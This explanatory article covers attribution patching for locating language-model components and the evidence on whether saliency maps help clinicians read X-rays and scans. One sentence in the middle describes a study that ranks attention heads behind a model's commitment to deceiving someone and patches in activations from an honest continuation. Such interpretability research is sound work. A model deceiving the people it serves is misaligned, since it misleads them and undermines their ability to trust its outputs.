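Researchers who study language models use gradients in almost the same way, but on a model's internal values instead of pixels. They try to find which components produce a certain answer. A component might be a single neuron or an attention head, which passes information between words.

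The direct method is activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in the city of" with "Paris". A researcher runs the first prompt, replaces the value of one attention head with its value from the second prompt, and measures how far the score for "Rome" falls relative to "Paris". This takes a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (*AtP\**, 2024) count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

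Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*M*/∂*a*

Here *a* and *a*′ are the component's values for the first and second prompts, and *M* is the score being measured. This is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed. Unlike most saliency maps, it predicts the result of a specific experiment, so researchers can run that experiment and measure the estimate's error.

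Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how parts of a model affect its output, can be far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for the connections between components and found an R² of 0.27, so the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects. On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

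Saturation causes some of the errors, as it does for pixels. An attention head converts its inputs into weights between 0 and 1, and for a single input this conversion follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Suppose *z* is 6 for the first prompt and 0 for the second. The weight changes by −0.498, from 0.998 to 0.5, but the curve is nearly flat at 6, so the gradient-based estimate of the change is only −0.015. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

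Kramár's group also describes errors from cancellation. A component may raise the score by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the total becomes 0.1 and the component looks unimportant. To reduce these errors, they block the gradient at one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. With both changes, the method misses fewer important components, but they still recommend checking the top-ranked ones by actually patching them.

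Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with second derivatives:

corrected effect = δ · ∂*M*/∂*a* + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

where δ is *a*′ − *a* and *H* is the table of second derivatives. In the attention example, this gives −0.059, which is still far from −0.498. If the change from 6 to 0 is split into five equal steps, with a new correction at each, the estimate becomes −0.488. Splitting the change into steps resembles Integrated Gradients.

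Their experiments cover 14 combinations of model and task. The error is the average for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
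| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well for some tasks but hardly at all for recalling facts. A single step can make the estimate worse when the change is large, as it did for Pythia. Five steps take ten backward passes per component, so Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only estimates whose second-derivative term is large compared with the first-derivative term. On Pythia, this rule flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the estimates it flagged were false alarms.

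*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) relies on the errors being systematic. In GPT-2, four components account for 80% of the error, and a component with a large error on one set of prompts tends to have a large error on another. Measuring a few components exactly therefore makes it possible to correct other estimates.

The people who use attribution patching are researchers with full access to a model, and they usually treat it as a first filter. *The Point of No Return* (2026), for example, ranks attention heads by their estimated contribution to a sentence where a model commits to deceiving someone, then replaces the activations over that sentence with those from an honest continuation.

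### From a suspicion to a test

Developers of image classifiers can use a map as a first filter too. For a network that estimates age from X-rays of hands, they might proceed as follows:

1. Collect suspicions from several sources. Maps of correct predictions are one, preferably sorted into groups. Average images for each class and accuracy at each hospital are others, and they may reveal a blur or a difference in contrast that no map would.
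2. Turn a suspicion into a prediction that could fail, such as "adding the hospital's tag makes the network choose the youngest age group".
3. Add the tag to X-rays that the network assigns to other groups, and remove it from those that have it. Make the same changes with random patches of equal size, and count how often the answer changes in each case.
4. If the tag matters, correct the training data, for example by giving every age group the same share of tagged images, and train the network again.
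5. Repeat the third step on the new network.

Adding the tag and removing it can give different results. A network that can recognise the hospital from many parts of the picture may not react when the tag is removed, even though it would react if the tag were added to another hospital's X-ray. If neither change has an effect, the developer can rule out the tag, but not the hospital, as an influence on the network. To test for the hospital's influence, they can vary how the age groups in the training data are divided between hospitals, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia cases, and see whether accuracy at another hospital changes.

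## Do saliency maps help clinicians?

Medicine is the main test of saliency maps outside model development. A radiologist usually knows little about the model but can judge the image. If a network reports fluid around the left lung and the map marks the right shoulder, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the result.

Whether a saliency map helps clinicians depends on whether it points to the disease, whether doctors make better decisions with it, and whether it looks different when the model is wrong. These are easy to confuse, but a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a map could mark every tumour precisely and never change a diagnosis, because the radiologist had already seen the tumours.

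### Does the map point to the disease?

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. They used CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and their outlines served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists then marked the same findings independently, which showed how closely experts agree with one another. Saporta and colleagues scored the maps and the second group of radiologists in two ways:

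- Overlap is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. (For a map, they drew the outline around its brighter part.)
- Hit rate is how often the single most representative point, which for a map is its brightest pixel, falls inside the correct outline.

Judging a saliency map by its overlap and by its brightest point can give different results. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the map's overlap was only 0.078, but its brightest point was in the right place.

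Grad-CAM on a DenseNet generally did best, but on average its overlap was about a quarter worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% worse. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% worse and its hit rate 66% worse. The gap was also larger for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of this. If the X-ray shows an area 35 centimetres wide, each cell of a 10 by 10 grid covers a 3.5-centimetre square. A round nodule 2 centimetres across fills about a quarter of one cell, so even a map that marked only the correct cell would have an overlap of just 0.26.

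Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue). These areas often have no sharp border, so experts may outline them differently. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding.

The comparison covers only locating findings, not diagnosing them. The radiologists knew which findings were present, and Saporta and colleagues scored a map only when the network had correctly detected the finding. They also combined 30 networks for each result. The best single network had lower overlap than the combination for all ten findings and a lower hit rate for six, so a hospital that runs one network may get worse maps.

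A network can be accurate even when its map points to the wrong place. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had an AUC of 0.969, one of its highest, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have recognised the devices from something outside the outlines, or Grad-CAM may have misrepresented what the network used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell which. The difference matters to a developer, but in either case a doctor can't rely on the map to find the tube.

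Chapagai and colleagues found a similar gap with networks trained on the NIH X-rays. They measured the hit rate, or how often Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the finding, for 520 findings in the Stanford images, including those the networks missed. It was 57.5% for a DenseNet and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Among all 827 findings that radiologists had outlined at Stanford, the DenseNet's hit rate was 54.1% and the transformer's was 36.8%. When only findings that each network reported as present were counted, the DenseNet's rate rose to 68.7%, while the transformer's fell to 15.1%.

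The results also depended heavily on the disease. The DenseNet's map hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts in the NIH images but only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in X-rays from Hanoi. A heart is large and always in roughly the same place, while pleural thickening is often a thin strip along the edge of the lung. The maps therefore seem to work best for findings that radiologists can easily locate without them.

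Saliency maps do much better when clinicians are asked whether they look right. Clinicians who reviewed heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net* judged that 95% completely or partly matched the expected abnormality, though the review covered only correct predictions. A large, smooth patch over a lung will also partly cover most abnormalities that can occur there. Saporta's radiologists provided a stricter test because they marked the X-rays without seeing a map.

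### Do doctors make better diagnoses with maps?

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution methods appeared in 37 of the studies, and Grad-CAM was the most common, with 20. The table shows how often studies that explicitly measured an outcome reported a positive effect, for explanations of all kinds:

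| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical usefulness, mostly as rated by clinicians | 22 | 91% |
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 76% |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Safety, such as not following wrong predictions | 6 | 33% |

The ratings are favourable, but clinicians can be wrong about how well they understand a map. In one study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated their understanding of six kinds of AI output. More trust also helps patients only if doctors place it in correct predictions.

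The 68% for diagnostic decisions looks like better evidence, but it depends on what each study compared. In one of the most careful studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well:

| What the neurosurgeons had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
| Scan and prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, prediction and map | 88.5% |

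The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but adding the map did not significantly improve it further. The map added 0.8 percentage points, or seven more correct answers out of 875 if every surgeon read every scan. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the maps, 31% changed for the worse. Ud Din and colleagues still count the study as positive because overall accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. In other studies among the 23 positive ones, the improvement attributed to the explanation may also have come from the prediction.

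Only a comparison between an AI with saliency maps and the same AI without them can show whether the maps themselves help. In a study of orthopaedists, adding saliency maps to an AI's predictions did not improve the accuracy of 16 readers. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, accuracy fell as the system added more detail to its predictions, including maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians also found the more detailed versions harder to understand.

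In the review's only real-time test in an emergency department, 45 physicians saw an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. They did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. The predictions had no effect either, so this result does not show that the maps failed on their own.

Some results are more encouraging. A prospective study at three centres that used Grad-CAM reported a significant improvement in diagnosis, though here too the improvement could have come from the model's prediction rather than the map. Two studies found that clinicians were more accurate after seeing attribution-based explanations than before, but the studies had only nine and four participants. In another study, 16 clinicians were more accurate with class activation maps built from lower-level features and shown in traditional colours than with maps built from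 higher-level features. So the design of a map can matter, even if the average map adds little.

### What a second reading can't show

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, so errors fell from about 30 per 912 images to about one.

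This design can't show that the maps caused the improvement. The radiologists always read the images without the maps first, so reading them again with the maps also gave them a second chance to notice what they had missed. A control group that read the images twice without maps would have shown how much the second look alone helped. Three readers are also too few to generalize to other radiologists.

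A map can also reveal the network's answer. If the radiologists could tell from the heatmap that the network suspected cancer, they might have benefited as much from just being told so. Nady and colleagues give their network's test accuracy as 99% in some parts of the paper and 99.9% in others. If it was equally accurate on these 912 images, a radiologist who copied its answers would have done about as well as the radiologists with maps. All the images came from a single public collection, so the study also can't show what would happen at a hospital where the network makes more mistakes.

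Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a network that did make many mistakes. They asked 94 radiographers, 54 of them students, to look for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands. The participants first saw the X-ray alone, then a heatmap, and finally the network's diagnosis with its confidence. This order separates the effect of the map from that of a stated diagnosis. The network was right in 12 of the 21 examinations. These are the participants' average accuracies:

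| Examinations | X-ray alone | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Network right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Network wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormal | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| Normal | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

Averaged over examinations, the heatmap made almost no difference overall, though the raw counts show a slight fall, from 52.7% to 51.6%. It did make participants significantly worse at recognising abnormal X-rays. The paper's table gives a fall of about 4 percentage points, but its text gives a fall of about 8, from 65.9% to 57.6%. A map that marks healthy bone might draw attention away from a fracture, but the study didn't test this.

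Students reported that the heatmap had changed their mind in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. The students' average accuracy fell from 49.9% to 45.6%, while the radiographers' stayed at about 57%.

Stating the diagnosis appears to have helped much more than showing the map, but part of that gain could come from the study's design. Participants judged the heatmap one image at a time, and the diagnosis only after seeing all the images of the examination again. Conditions were also far from clinical, since 43% of participants used a mobile phone. The study is therefore better evidence that a weak network's maps can mislead people than of how much they would mislead radiologists at a workstation.

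Small samples and weak designs are common in this field. The median study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. At least 21 of the 51 studies checked the maps by eye or asked for opinions without measuring whether anyone's diagnoses changed. The largest study found that its 118 participants trusted counterfactual explanations (altered images) more than LIME or LRP maps and were more satisfied with them, but the participants weren't medical experts, so doctors might respond differently.

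Evidence that doctors do better with explanations other than saliency maps comes mostly from small studies. Ten radiologists rated attribution maps for prostate MRI poorly and complained that the maps marked the wrong places. A companion study found that the maps did not help radiologists detect lesions. Seven radiologists who used interactive explanations based on medical concepts scored scans more accurately. These results justify testing concepts against maps directly, but they don't prove that concepts work better, because the studies of maps and concepts used different designs.

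### Relying too much on a wrong prediction

Average accuracy can improve even if a map doesn't help doctors recognise mistakes. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about whether 100 X-rays show pneumonia, and the AI is right about 60 of them. After seeing an impressive map, the radiologist gives way in 20 of the 100 cases, regardless of who is right. On average, 12 of these changes correct an error and 8 introduce one, so the radiologist gets four more answers right. At another hospital, where the AI is right in only 40 of the 100 disagreements, giving way in the same manner would mean four fewer correct answers on average.

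Studies therefore need to include wrong predictions and report the results for them separately. Only six studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues explicitly tested whether explanations made doctors safer in this sense. One deliberately included misclassified cases, and its ten clinicians agreed with the AI 86% of the time, whichever kind of explanation they saw. In another study, explanations based on concepts and typical examples raised six clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions, so this problem isn't unique to heatmaps.

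A larger experiment, which the review discusses but doesn't count, collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists. Heatmaps did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical information. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so technical faults in Grad-CAM or another method can't explain the result. An eye-tracking study may partly explain it, because physicians looked at saliency explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

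A model can also be consistently wrong, for example by overdiagnosing one group of patients. In principle, explanations should help most with this kind of error, because the same unsuitable feature could appear in case after case. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomized study in which clinicians judged patient vignettes with help from a systematically biased model. According to Chapagai and colleagues, showing explanations did not offset the harm done by the model. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of first and second readings, although doctors may treat vignettes differently from their own patients.

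Some explanations are designed to make doctors think before they accept a prediction. In one study, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and their accuracy improved. In another, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such explanations work because doctors have to compare alternatives, whereas they can look at a heatmap passively. That is plausible, but these studies are too small to establish it.

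### Can a map reveal errors at a new hospital?

A map might still be useful as an automatic warning if maps for wrong predictions differed measurably from maps for correct ones. In Saporta and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident. But a hospital can display the model's confidence without a map, so the map would have to provide information that the confidence doesn't.

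Chapagai and colleagues tested this with 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They trained a DenseNet and a vision transformer on other NIH images. With 12 possible findings per X-ray, each model made 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

For each flagged finding, the researchers measured how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest, relative to an even map. They measured confidence by how far the model's output was above its threshold for reporting the finding, and by how closely its outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image agreed. They then used half of the NIH test patients to combine these measures into an error detector, as a developer might before selling the model to other hospitals.

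The table shows the DenseNet results. The first two columns of figures are AUCs for telling correct flags from false alarms, where 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how the detector's AUC changed when the researchers added the map measure to the two confidence measures.

| Hospital | Map concentration | Distance above threshold | Change from adding the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
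| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The maps added almost nothing to the detector's performance at the NIH and reduced it in Hanoi. For the transformer, the changes were between 0 and +0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, Chapagai and colleagues rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

Maps for wrong answers usually looked reasonable too, because a class activation map shows the same evidence that produced the score. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's flags had a map that was less concentrated on the chest than one spread evenly across the image. A radiologist who took a highlighted shoulder or image corner as the sign of an error would almost never get a warning.

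The detector did worse in Hanoi because the relation between maps and errors had reversed. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right. LIME and SHAP maps from the DenseNet changed in the same direction between the two sites, but the relation did not reverse for the transformer's maps.

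Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of diseases. For example, maps for enlarged hearts might always be concentrated on the chest, while maps for fluid are more spread out. If most flags for enlarged hearts are wrong at one hospital and right at another, concentration will seem to predict errors at the first and correct answers at the second, even if it doesn't help anyone tell a true enlarged heart from a false one at either. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, the DenseNet's map measure was typically close to chance at both the NIH (0.51) and Hanoi (0.53).

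Recalibrating the detector with labelled X-rays from each new hospital did not help it recognise false alarms either. Recalibration did help it recognise findings the models had missed, by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and new hospital. Maps for missed findings tended to be more concentrated than maps for findings that were truly absent, presumably because the network had detected some evidence but not enough to cross the threshold. This is the best result for the maps in the study, but the researchers added the analysis later, and using it would require local labels, as well as maps for findings the model did not report.

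No clinician read the maps in this preprint, so it can't show how radiologists would use them. It also reduces each map to a single number, which can't distinguish a highlight on the diseased lung from one on the healthy lung. A radiologist could make that distinction and reject the finding if the highlight was on the healthy lung. But the radiologist would first have to see that the lung is healthy, which would be a reason to reject the finding even without a map. The map would then be useful for directing attention to a place, not for explaining the model.

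The NIH labels are another weakness. A program extracted them from written reports, so some apparent false alarms may be real findings. Radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images by consensus, but the Stanford set includes only 10 lung lesions and 16 collapsed lungs, so the results for those findings are imprecise.

The DenseNet's confidence was a modest guide to which flags were false alarms, but a better one than how concentrated its maps were. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half of its Hanoi flags with the highest confidence, the share of false alarms fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered the share only to 50.3%, and slightly increased it at the NIH.

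The heatmaps a radiologist was likely to see would not have revealed the most serious failure at Stanford. With the threshold chosen at the NIH, the DenseNet detected 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs (oedema), down from 42.4%, although it still ranked patients with the condition above those without it fairly well. A system that shows heatmaps only for the findings it reports would have shown no oedema heatmap for nearly all the patients who had the condition. Chapagai and colleagues recommend that hospitals use local labelled X-rays to adjust the thresholds before relying on the model.
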